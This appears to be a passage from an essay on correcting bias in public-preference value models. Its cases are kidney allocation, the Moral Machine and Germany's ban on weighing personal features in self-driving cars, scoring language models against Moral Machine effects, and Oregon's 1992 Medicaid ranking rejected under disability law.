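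For prejudice, they would start with blinding, then use a post-hoc audit to correct any remaining influence. For ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and see whether their judgments change. For confusion, they would vary the number of features each patient has, perhaps three, six or nine. If a feature matters only when there are nine, the respondent may have been overwhelmed, or the extra facts may have changed the feature's significance.

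The corrected model predicts what a person would decide if informed, rational and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine a surgeon who is called at three in the morning and has minutes to choose a recipient. The surgeon could compare this groggy first choice with the prediction of a model trained on hundreds of earlier judgments and corrected for bias. If the two disagreed, the surgeon would have reason to stop and think or consult others.

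The weak point is deciding which judgment is mistaken when two conflict. Suppose someone says that race shouldn't matter but gives the kidney to the white patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would trust the general statement. The philosopher Frances Kamm warns against assuming that a judgment about a case is wrong because it conflicts with a plausible principle. The case may show that the principle was too simple, as happened when some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees changed their minds about which features were relevant. For race, the best reply is to show people the conflict and ask which judgment they stand by, even though most would probably give up their choice of patient. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no chance to discuss the arguments and might have answered differently if they had.

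Even for race, this method can't justify every exclusion. Many of the 43.6% who gave the vaccine to the minority patient may have thought they were making up for an injustice, and they wouldn't necessarily call that bias. A rule that bars any use of race overrides their judgment.

### Preferences that don't count even if people stand by them

Some philosophers would discard certain preferences whether or not people endorse them. The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from those a utilitarian tries to satisfy. Harsanyi reasons that we consider other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. Harsanyi also distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones, which people form by considering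 everyone's interests impartially. Heath (1988) objects that applying the theory would probably violate one of its own basic principles and would threaten individual liberty.

Harsanyi's rule would be hard to apply to survey data because it depends on people's motives, and a choice against a heavy drinker doesn't show whether the respondent felt resentment or had a medical concern.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin counts only preferences about one's own share and excludes "external" preferences, which concern what other people should get. In one of his examples, healthy citizens with racist views want scarce medicine to go to a white man, although a black man needs it more. If a government counts their wishes, the black man's chance of treatment depends partly on how little others respect him. Dworkin also excludes kind external preferences, since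 counting them would give more than an equal share to people whom others happen to like. The economist Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious.

Taken literally, Dworkin's rule would exclude every answer in a transplant survey, because nearly all the respondents are healthy and every answer concerns what somebody else should get. One can defend the survey by treating the answers as evidence about what is fair rather than as wishes to satisfy, but this defence works only as far as the respondents are good judges of fairness.

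In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin defends filtering preferences before adding them up, and contrasts this with blocking unacceptable results afterward. Dropping race from a value model filters the input, while the kidney program's rule that at least as many patients must receive a kidney as before filters the output. Goodin argues partly that people don't want all of their own preferences to count, which is close to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's view. He also argues that we respect preferences because we respect people, so we owe no respect to preferences that degrade others. That argument would still apply to the preferences of a racist who had thought carefully about them and didn't regret them.

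### By what right can an analyst overrule the public?

The public pays for many hospitals and supplies the organs, so it has a claim to more than consultation. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that paying for public hospitals gives people some right to have their values represented, and add that a hospital may lose support if it ignores those values. Simon Haeder, co-author of the experiment with names, suggests in the Texas A&M University article that following public opinion more closely might lead more people to become donors. If analysts can delete whatever they consider biased, the model may end up representing their values instead of the public's.

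Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, argues that a survey can show what people believe is fair but can't make those beliefs correct. If popularity determined what is fair, a society that approved of slavery could not have been mistaken. Survey respondents decide what is fair by thinking about the question, not by looking up a poll, and Persad takes this as a sign that moral reasoning is the right method.

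Persad still sees a use for surveys, partly because of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, a large group will probably be right if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice cuts each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Persad notes that people's judgments are often not independent. A large survey can therefore make an analyst more confident in an error that many respondents share.

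Persad rejects allocation by race, gender, national origin or religion, whatever respondents prefer or would prefer after reflection, because it entrenches social divisions and threatens civic equality. Public opinion matters more when a hospital puts a policy into practice, since a backlash can make a good policy unworkable, but popularity doesn't necessarily make a flawed policy better. Persad also discusses John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires officials to justify basic decisions with reasons that others can reasonably accept, and it is hard to see how they could justify a racial preference to the patient it puts last.

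A ban on using race can also have democratic authority of its own, because elected legislatures pass anti-discrimination laws. A medical association's guidance on age or drinking has a weaker claim to that authority.

Many of the Australians who left comments for Sypek and colleagues felt poorly equipped to decide who should get a kidney and wanted experts to do it. But leaving these decisions to doctors would change the values behind them. Five of the public's six most valued principles concerned equity, such as priority for those who had waited longest, while five of the health professionals' top six concerned getting the greatest overall benefit from the kidneys. Persad doubts that medical training gives anyone special expertise in choosing between these aims.

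### Age and drinking

Self-correction can do little about a weight that people both defend in general and apply in particular cases. Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001), in *Allocation of transplantable organs*, asked prospective jurors to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients. On average, they gave 33% of the organs to the group with a history of drinking or smoking and a worse prognosis. The prognosis could explain some of this, but people gave fewer organs to patients whose habit had caused their illness than to patients whose habit had only worsened their prospects. Better information about prognosis would probably not remove the whole weight, because some of it appears to be blame.

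Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg might still find some bias to correct. In Ubel and colleagues' experiment, people who had never smoked penalised unhealthy habits most and current smokers penalised them least. People may be favouring patients like themselves. But the difference doesn't show which group's judgment is distorted, so an analyst wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the weight on those habits.

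The BMJ blog post *Personal Responsibility Within Health Policy* (2016) argues that people blame patients for habits society disapproves of, such as smoking and drinking, but overlook others who are just as responsible for their condition. Someone persuaded by this could consistently either stop penalising drinkers or start penalising people who get hurt in dangerous sports. A hospital would need a further reason to remove the weight on drinking, for instance that doctors shouldn't judge how patients have lived.

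Age is easier to deal with if a hospital can replace it with expected benefit. Many people in the UK survey gave medical explanations, which supports this substitution. It also fits the BMA's position, which excludes age because age doesn't determine how much a patient will benefit from treatment.

That substitution would not satisfy Persad, who defends giving priority to the young for their own sake. Persad compares a 24-year-old who will die within a year without treatment and a 74-year-old who will die tomorrow. The 24-year-old is worse off over a whole lifetime, having had far less life, even if both would gain the same number of years. Persad considers any system that gives no priority to younger people seriously deficient. A hospital that follows the BMA therefore has to explain why the years a patient has already lived shouldn't count, rather than dismiss the weight the public gives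 to age as mere prejudice.

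## The Moral Machine and the German rules for self-driving cars

A self-driving car whose brakes fail may be unable to avoid hitting somebody. German law forbids the car from choosing its victim by age or any other personal feature. In the Moral Machine, an online survey with almost 40 million answers, however, people strongly preferred to save the young and leaned towards saving women, fit people and people of high status. Two psychologists have argued that people expressed these preferences largely because the survey gave them no way to choose equal treatment.

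### Forty million answers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made on a website. Each screen showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked the outcome they preferred.

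The site presented dilemmas in sessions of 13. One dilemma was entirely random, and two covered each of six factors: the characters' age, gender, fitness, social status, species and number. An age dilemma, for instance, set young characters against elderly ones. The site also varied three more factors at random: whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course.

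Awad and colleagues summarise each factor by its average effect, known technically as the average marginal component effect or AMCE. For age, this is a difference between two probabilities, averaged over all the combinations of the other factors:

effect of age = P(young characters survive) − P(elderly characters survive)

The effect of age was 0.49, meaning that in dilemmas between young and elderly characters, visitors saved the young 49 percentage points more often. One group survives whenever the other dies, so the two rates add up to 100%, and visitors saved the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%. Illegal crossing can't explain the difference, because the site set the other factors at random and elderly characters were no more likely than young ones to be crossing illegally.

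Awad and colleagues describe the effects of the other personal features as weaker but clear. Visitors favored women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Social status had the largest effect of the three and gender the smallest. In the charts of country averages, the effect ranges from about 0.2 to 0.5 for high status and from about 0 to 0.3 for being female, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 for being young.

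The effect of status was larger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that this may be because people who regularly encounter inequality absorb it into their moral preferences. If so, a value model fitted to their answers would reproduce that inequality.

The visitors were volunteers and don't represent the world's population. But among the 492,921 who gave personal details, both men and women preferred to save women, and none of the nine preferences changed direction when respondents were grouped by age, education, income, politics or religion.

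### Germany's ban on personal features

Germany had settled on a rule before these results appeared. In 2016 its transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, two car-company executives and a bishop, chaired by a former constitutional judge. The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. The table compares the commission's rules with the Moral Machine's results, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest.

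| Factor | Visitors preferred to save | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Requires this |
| Number | More people over fewer | Says it may be justifiable |
| Age | Young over elderly | Prohibits this |
| Law | People crossing legally | Has no explicit rule |
| Social status | High over low | Prohibits this as a personal feature, without naming it |
| Fitness | Fit over overweight | Prohibits this |
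| Gender | Women over men | Prohibits this |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Says those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved |
| Intervention | Whoever survives if the car stays on course | Has no explicit rule |

Awad and colleagues write that the ban clearly clashes with the preference for saving the young. They don't conclude that Germany should drop it, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

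The commission's explanation starts from human dignity, citing a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. Yet the commission also says that programming a car to keep the number of victims low could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so everyone has reason to accept such a program. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It still refuses to let a car kill one person to save several, and its members could not agree on what the car should do when all of those people are already in danger.

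This argument about shared risk helps explain why age differs from number. A 75-year-old pedestrian knows in advance that a car programmed to save the young will put her at greater risk. One reply is that everybody is young before they are old, so a rule favouring the young might still benefit each person over a whole life. That reply works better for age than for gender, but people who are already old when the first such cars arrive would get little of that benefit.

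Four years after the report, the German federal government included the ban in a bill on driverless cars, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The bill requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal features. The bill became law in July 2021. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, say the act is meant to provide a legal framework for Level 4 driving, in which a car drives itself without human help under defined conditions.

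The clause is a narrow constraint-based exclusion. It applies only when the car has to endanger somebody, and it restricts what the system may weigh. It still allows a car to recognise children and slow down because they might run into the road. It would not obviously cover a car whose cameras detect some groups of people less reliably than others, even though those people would then face more danger.

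Enforcement depends heavily on the manufacturer. Under the bill, it must make a binding declaration that the car meets the technical requirements before the motor transport authority approves the car. The car's owner must also store data about accidents and near misses, including speed, position, weather and software version, but the bill's list doesn't mention what the car detected about the people around it. An auditor checking whether age had affected the car's behavior in a real crash would need other evidence, such as tests of the software in simulated accidents.

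### A voting system built from the same answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine data to build a program that would make the choice for the car. They had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. They fitted a separate model to each voter and then combined the models.

Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the characters of each type, such as girls, elderly men, female doctors and dogs. The others record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. A voter's model has a weight for each number, and it predicts the voter's choice between outcomes x and z like this:

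P(voter prefers x to z) = Φ(weighted sum for x − weighted sum for z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the two sums into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in the moment before a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore averaged the voters' weights in advance, so the car only has to pick the outcome with the highest average score. They prove that, when preferences have the form the averaged model describes, this outcome would also be a winner under a wide range of voting rules. The rules must treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and an outcome must never lose because it gained support.

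They then checked the shortcut on 3,000 test cases. The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures don't measure how well the individual models represent the voters, each of whom had answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights in the model.

Age, gender, fitness and profession all remained in the finished system. Noothigattu and colleagues ask in their discussion whether gender and profession should determine who lives, and they leave ethical and legal principles to future work. Averaging can cancel out individual mistakes, as they point out, but men and women both favoured women, so that preference survives.

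To remove gender from this system, an analyst would have to give men and women the same weight, male and female doctors the same weight, and so on for each pair, because the model has no single weight for gender. Complying with the German rule would require giving all 18 types of human character the same weight. The car's choice could still depend on how many people were in each group, whether they were passengers and whether they were crossing legally. If the choice were between one girl and one elderly man in otherwise identical positions, the scores would tie, and the car would need a default such as staying on course.

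Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a different way to add legal principles later. The car would follow a principle whenever it settles the case, and would otherwise fall back on the vote. This could work for a rule such as "save humans before animals", which can settle a choice between the two. But a ban on using age doesn't settle which of two people to save, so the car would fall back on the vote and use age after all. An exclusion therefore has to apply to the voting model itself.

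### When people could ask for equal treatment

The dispute over method is about whether people wanted cars to use these features at all. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how companies should program self-driving cars. Each question dealt with one feature. A random half of the participants had to choose which group the car should favour, for example whether it should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

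Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of people, and about 80% chose it when the choice was between children and elderly people.

Bigman and Gray say that their forced answers closely match the Moral Machine's results. The direction matches, but the size of the gender effect doesn't. Their result amounts to a gap of 75 percentage points between women and men, whereas gender had one of the weakest effects in the Moral Machine. This is probably because Moral Machine visitors who cared little about gender could decide by something else, such as who was crossing illegally. Bigman and Gray's participants had no other difference to consider, like those in the kidney study who compared patients differing only in age.

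In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues similarly argue that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could decide by the other factors. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This is a good argument that a forced choice doesn't automatically create a preference. But the responses didn't show whether a visitor had ignored age on principle, and Awad and colleagues concede that nobody could explicitly ask for equality.

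Awad and colleagues object mainly to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey. The first two answers mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that an equally accurate third answer would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

Bigman and Gray had partly tested this with 843 other Americans. In the new version, the third answer had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, according to the reply, so the wording mattered. Still, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to save people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred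 to allow a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered personal features.

The reply also contains new data from the Moral Machine website. After finishing their 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each of the nine factors. A slider started near the preference that the site had estimated from the visitor's own choices, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. The page never mentioned killing. More than 99% of the visitors who saw it moved at least one slider, which gave Awad and colleagues 585,531 sets of answers. Here are the two sets of results side by side:

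| Feature | Chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's surveys | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% (second wording) | Equal treatment |
| Fitness | 88.8% (second wording) | Equal treatment |
| Social status | 84.7% (second wording) | Equal treatment |
| Age | About 80% (first wording) | Save the young |

Status is the clearest case of a weight that people would not endorse. Visitors favoured people of high status in the dilemmas, then moved the status slider to equality. Awad and colleagues read this as an implicit bias that the visitors would probably be unhappy to see a car act on. The result is more convincing because each slider started near the visitor's earlier choices, so anyone who wanted equality had to move it.

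It remains unclear whether people want self-driving cars to take age into account. The starting position of the Moral Machine's slider may have kept some visitors' answers close to their earlier choices, while the mild wording of Bigman and Gray's third answer may have led people to choose equal treatment. The visitors were also volunteers, whereas Bigman and Gray tried to match their main samples to the national populations. Neither method shows that the public would accept the German ban on using age, so the ban has to be justified by the commission's argument about dignity and risk.

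### How a third answer changes the weight

Adding an option for equal treatment is a form of constraint-based exclusion. It changes the answers people can give, so it can remove a weight before anyone fits a model. In Bigman and Gray's results for gender, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give women a score about seven times as high as men's (87.7 divided by 12.3), which is a weight of 1.96 on the natural logarithmic scale. When participants could ask for equal treatment, 97.9% did. Even if the other 2.1% all wanted to save women, counting each request for equal treatment as half a vote for women and half for men would give women 51.05% of the vote and reduce the weight to about 0.04.

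The analyst has to count those answers, though, because discarding them as missing data would leave a model fitted only to the 2.1% who wanted the car to discriminate. Even 0.04 could determine the outcome when the two groups were otherwise equal, as tiny differences in score did in the kidney exchange.

A third option, like the vote on features in the kidney study, can exclude only features that most people already want excluded, such as gender. If most people still favoured the young after reading a carefully worded question, the model would learn a weight on age, and a German manufacturer would have to remove it.

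Bigman and Gray consider a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white characters. They write that the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that this would not have meant people wanted to share the road with racist cars. Programming cars to follow those answers would have built the bias into them.

### Scoring language models against the public's choices

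Researchers now use the same nine effects to judge large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of such models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Most versions answered 10,000 dilemmas, and those that reason at length before answering got 5,000. Takemoto then calculated the nine effects for each model and measured their distance from the human effects:

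distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Each m is the model's effect for one factor, and each h is the human effect. Takemoto treats a shorter distance as better alignment with human preferences. Larger models generally had shorter distances, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length also had shorter distances, especially the smaller ones.

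The formula penalises any difference from the human effects, including a refusal to discriminate. A model that matches people perfectly on eight factors but ignores age, as German law requires of a car, has a distance of 0.49, while a model that also copies the human preference for the young gets a perfect score of 0. The formula also penalises ignoring gender or social status. For status, it penalises a model even for following the most common slider setting, because the human effect is calculated from the dilemmas.

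Takemoto uses "alignment" to mean agreement with the Moral Machine's overall results, and doesn't present those results as a universal moral standard. But Takemoto also recommends larger models, or models that reason at length, for safety-critical uses, saying they are more reliable. Part of their advantage could come from copying preferences that a regulator would prohibit. Takemoto has published all nine effects for every model, so other researchers can check how much of it does.

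One remedy is to drop gender and status and calculate the distance from the other seven factors. Another is to keep them but replace the human effects with a target of zero. To see the difference, suppose the human effects are 0.1 for gender and 0.3 for status, and imagine three models that match people except where the table says otherwise:

| Imaginary model | All nine human effects | Gender and status dropped | Gender and status set to zero |
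|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender and status | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Undervalues saving more people by 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Has a status effect of 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 |

When the score uses all nine human effects as targets, the best-scoring model gives too little weight to how many people die but copies the public's bias. Dropping gender and status leaves the impartial model tied for first with a model that strongly favours the rich, because the score no longer includes status. Keeping gender and status but setting their targets to zero ranks the impartial model first and the one that favours the rich last. For a car on German roads, the targets for age and fitness would have to be zero as well.

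Even the corrected score would rely on a forced choice, because Takemoto counts an answer as valid only if the model picks one of the two outcomes. An answer that the car should treat both groups equally would therefore not count towards the score, and a model could score as impartial only by choosing each group about equally often.

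## Oregon's health plan of 1992: a public survey rejected under disability law

In the surveys about kidneys and self-driving cars, age and gender were features of the people being compared, and an analyst could remove them and keep the rest of the model. Around 1990, Oregon asked residents how bad various states of health would be and used the answers to rank medical treatments for the poor. Removing disability from these answers was harder, because many of the states being rated were disabilities. In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, saying it valued disabled people's lives less than other lives.

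### From telephone ratings to a ranked list

Medicaid is a health programme for people on low incomes, which the states and the federal government fund together. Oregon wanted to extend it to everyone below the federal poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. In 1989 the legislature created a commission of 11 people, five of them doctors, to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would then pay for as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top.

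Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a detailed evaluation of the plan in May 1992. Terdal (2024) presented it again to Oregon's legislators in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The evaluation describes how the commission formed 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, then looked for a way to measure what each treatment achieved.

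Part of the measure came from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents in early 1990. As OTA explains in its appendix *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), respondents rated six limitations and 23 symptoms on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), imagining that each problem was permanent. They also rated a "best" state with no health problems. For a symptom, each person's answers gave a weight:

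weight = −(rating of the best state − rating of the symptom) / 100

Someone who rated the best state of health 90 and trouble talking 72 contributed a weight of −0.18 for trouble talking. The commission averaged these weights over all respondents. The average was −0.055 for wearing glasses, −0.373 for using a walker or wheelchair, and −0.560 for being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else. To find the value of a state of health, the commission started from 1 and added the weight of each problem in that state.

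Clinicians then estimated how likely patients were to be in each state after five years, with and without treatment. OTA's evaluation works through surgery for chronic infection of the middle ear, which ended up at line 355:

| State after five years | Value | Chance if untreated | Chance if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble learning or thinking, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
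| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| **Average value** | | **0.721** | **0.962** |

The difference between the two averages, 0.241, is the treatment's net benefit. Fewer deaths account for 0.14 of it. The other 0.10 depends on the weights from the survey, which determine how much it matters that a surviving child can hear and think clearly.

The commission first ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. The ear surgery cost $1,500 and its benefit lasted 69 years, so the cost per unit of benefit was:

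$1,500 / (0.241 × 69) = about $90

The unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by the value of the patient's health state during that year.

DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, explain why the commission, for which Coffman worked, gave up this formula. The formula ranked cheap cures for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. For the second attempt, the commissioners sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories, drawing on what people had said at public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first. The commissioners used net benefit mainly to order the pairs within each category. They then moved pairs up or down by hand, nearly a quarter of them by at least 100 lines.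 The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 pairs.

### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to replace the standard Medicaid benefits. HHS (1992) denied permission under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which bars state programmes from discriminating against disabled people. The department found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's. It invited Oregon to revise the plan and apply again.

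The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, which it said "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It cited research showing that people without a given disability systematically undervalue the lives of people who have it. Oregon's commission had noticed the same pattern in its own data. The 78 respondents who had used a walker or wheelchair gave this an average weight of −0.238, while the other 922 rated it worse, at −0.385. But the 40 respondents who had needed help with eating or going to the bathroom rated that somewhat worse than everyone else did.

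Oregon's lawyers didn't deny the bias but argued that it had little effect on the list. HHS replied that, according to Oregon's own statistics, replacing every survey value with a constant of 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one would move 161. The department also objected to the manual adjustments because the commissioners had based some of them on "quality of life" and "ability to function", two values that came out of the public meetings.

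In its refusal, the department cited two rankings. Liver transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol were at line 690, far below the funding cutoff, while transplants for other cirrhosis were at line 366. The department saw no medical reason for the gap and concluded that Oregon was refusing treatment because of alcoholism, which the Act treats as a disability. Drinking therefore has more legal protection than other habits, but Roggin (1994), in *The “Oregon Plan” and the ADA*, notes that the Act covers only people whose dependence substantially limits their lives, or whom others regard as limited by it, and not casual drinkers.

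The second ranking concerned premature babies. Oregon would not pay for life support for babies under 500 grams and 23 weeks, but ranked life support for heavier babies near the top of its list. It defended this by pointing out that only about one in ten of the smallest babies survived and that the survivors might well be disabled. The department objected to the kind of reasoning in the second point.

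The survey can't have put transplants for alcoholic patients at line 690. The commissioners had placed these transplants in an "essential" category, and OTA lists them among eight essential treatments that then fell below the funding line during the adjustments by hand. People at the public meetings had wanted low priority for illnesses related to lifestyle, including drinking, and their views may have influenced the commissioners. Removing only the survey would not have corrected the clearest example in the government's case.

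### One weight with two uses

Critics of the refusal thought the government had confused the value of a treatment with the value of a person. Oregon's list ranked treatments, using estimates for the typical patient with each condition. Treatment for pneumonia was at line 1, and a wheelchair user with pneumonia had the same claim to it as anyone else with the disease. According to Roggin, the legal scholar Alexander Capron accepted that the Act might bar a state from denying care to a group because of disability, but thought it absurd to read the Act as barring a state from treating other conditions first. Oregon's governor, Barbara Roberts, added that disability groups had helped set the priorities. Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, answered in a letter to *The New York Times* that many other such groups had written to him to object.

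Defenders of the refusal said that the survey had brought prejudice into the formula. Roggin also reports that the philosopher Paul Menzel considered it dangerous to rate the quality of other people's lives without first-hand knowledge of them.

Both sides had a point, because the formula used each weight in two ways. The weight on wheelchair use affected both the benefit calculated for getting someone out of a wheelchair and the benefit calculated for saving the life of someone who would need one. The table applies Oregon's formula to three imaginary treatments that always work. The first two save patients who would otherwise die, and the third helps patients who would survive anyway.

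| Weight on using a walker or wheelchair | Saves a life, full recovery | Saves a life, patient needs a wheelchair | Restores walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.373 (all respondents) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| −0.238 (respondents who had used one) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 (the constant in Oregon's test) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 (no weight) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the survey's average weight, saving someone who will need a wheelchair counts for 63% as much as saving someone who recovers fully. This values a disabled life less, whatever Oregon intended. The critics were right about the last column, where a treatment that restores walking counts as having no benefit if the weight is zero.

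An analyst can delete the weight on race from an additive model, but Oregon couldn't do the same with disability because it was part of the scale on which the formula measured benefit. Replacing the survey's weights with those of disabled people would have reduced the discount in the third column, but it would also have lowered the value of treating disability. OTA reported in an appendix that using the ratings of people with experience of a problem usually moved treatments for it down the list. The overall effect on coverage was small, as three treatments moved above the funding line and three moved below it.

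The constant of 0.5 wouldn't have removed the discount either, and for a patient who needs a wheelchair it would have made the discount larger. The test showed that the survey affected the order of the list, which was the point in dispute with Oregon's lawyers, but it didn't produce an unbiased list to compare it with. Capron objected that a constant would suggest that people regard all outcomes as equally good.

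The formula could instead count every life saved as 1.00 and apply the weight only to patients who would survive without treatment. The wheelchair row would then be 1.00, 1.00 and 0.37. But a life-saving treatment that also prevents paralysis would score no higher than one that doesn't, and the 0.37 would still depend on whose ratings the state used.

The weights had other problems besides prejudice. Oregon's weight for using a wheelchair under one's own control was −0.373, but it was only −0.060 in Kaplan's earlier California survey, from which Oregon had adapted its questions. OTA suspected that the order of the questions caused the difference. Oregon's respondents rated some limitations in combination, and the analysts found the weight of one limitation by subtracting the rating of the others. Wheelchair use was the last limitation left, so its weight measured the whole drop from the best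 state. The weight for living in a hospital or nursing home measured only the extra loss for someone already in a wheelchair who needed help with eating. As a result, living in a nursing home counted as a smaller loss of quality of life (−0.049) than wearing glasses (−0.055).

More than a third of respondents also contradicted themselves, for instance by rating a symptom above the best health state. Poor people, Medicaid recipients and members of minorities, the people the plan was most likely to affect, did so more often. OTA concluded on measurement grounds that no state should yet use such weights to allocate care, so it did not have to decide whether the survey broke disability law.

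### What Oregon removed and what it kept

Oregon submitted a revised plan in November 1992. According to Roggin, the commission removed all the survey data and stopped using "quality of life" and "ability to function" as reasons for moving a treatment by hand. It kept the clinicians' estimates and ranked treatments first by how well they prevented death, then by how often they returned patients to a symptom-free state, and then by cost. It also kept the adjustments by hand, now in blocks of 25 lines, and the public's preferences for services such as maternity care and prevention.

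The commission changed both of the disputed rankings. It placed all liver transplants for cirrhosis on line 132, but patients who continued the habit that had damaged their liver were ineligible, on the ground that the transplant was much less likely to work. It also merged the treatment of all babies under 2,500 grams into a single line near the top.

The Bush administration left the decision to the Clinton administration, which approved the plan on 19 March 1993 with 29 conditions. One condition required Oregon to drop the second ranking criterion as well. Some disabled people can never be free of symptoms, so ranking treatments by whether they leave patients symptom-free could count against them. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* attributes the further changes to a Justice Department opinion from that January. Oregon then ranked treatments by whether they prevented death, broke ties by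 cost, and listed any remaining ties alphabetically.

This is close to the bottom row of the table. The formula no longer discounted a life for disability, but it also gave no credit for restoring someone's hearing or ability to walk, so the commissioners had to add that credit by hand. DiPrete and Coffman report that the commissioners' subjective judgment became more important because the government had ruled out most objective measures of health. They also report that many of the public's values, including some from the telephone survey, returned to the list through that judgment. It is much harder to show that a commissioner undervalued disabled people when moving a treatment down 25 lines than to look up a weight of −0.373 and challenge it.

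### Later rules on measures of benefit

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. It also bars similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability.

In May 2024 the federal health department issued a broader rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The rule bars these programmes from denying or limiting care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. It took effect that July, and Texas and 16 other states sued in September to overturn it, mainly over other provisions. The rule's wording fits the case in the third column of the table, where Oregon's formula gave less credit for saving a disabled patient. As written,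 the rule does not forbid a state to give credit for restoring someone's ability to walk.

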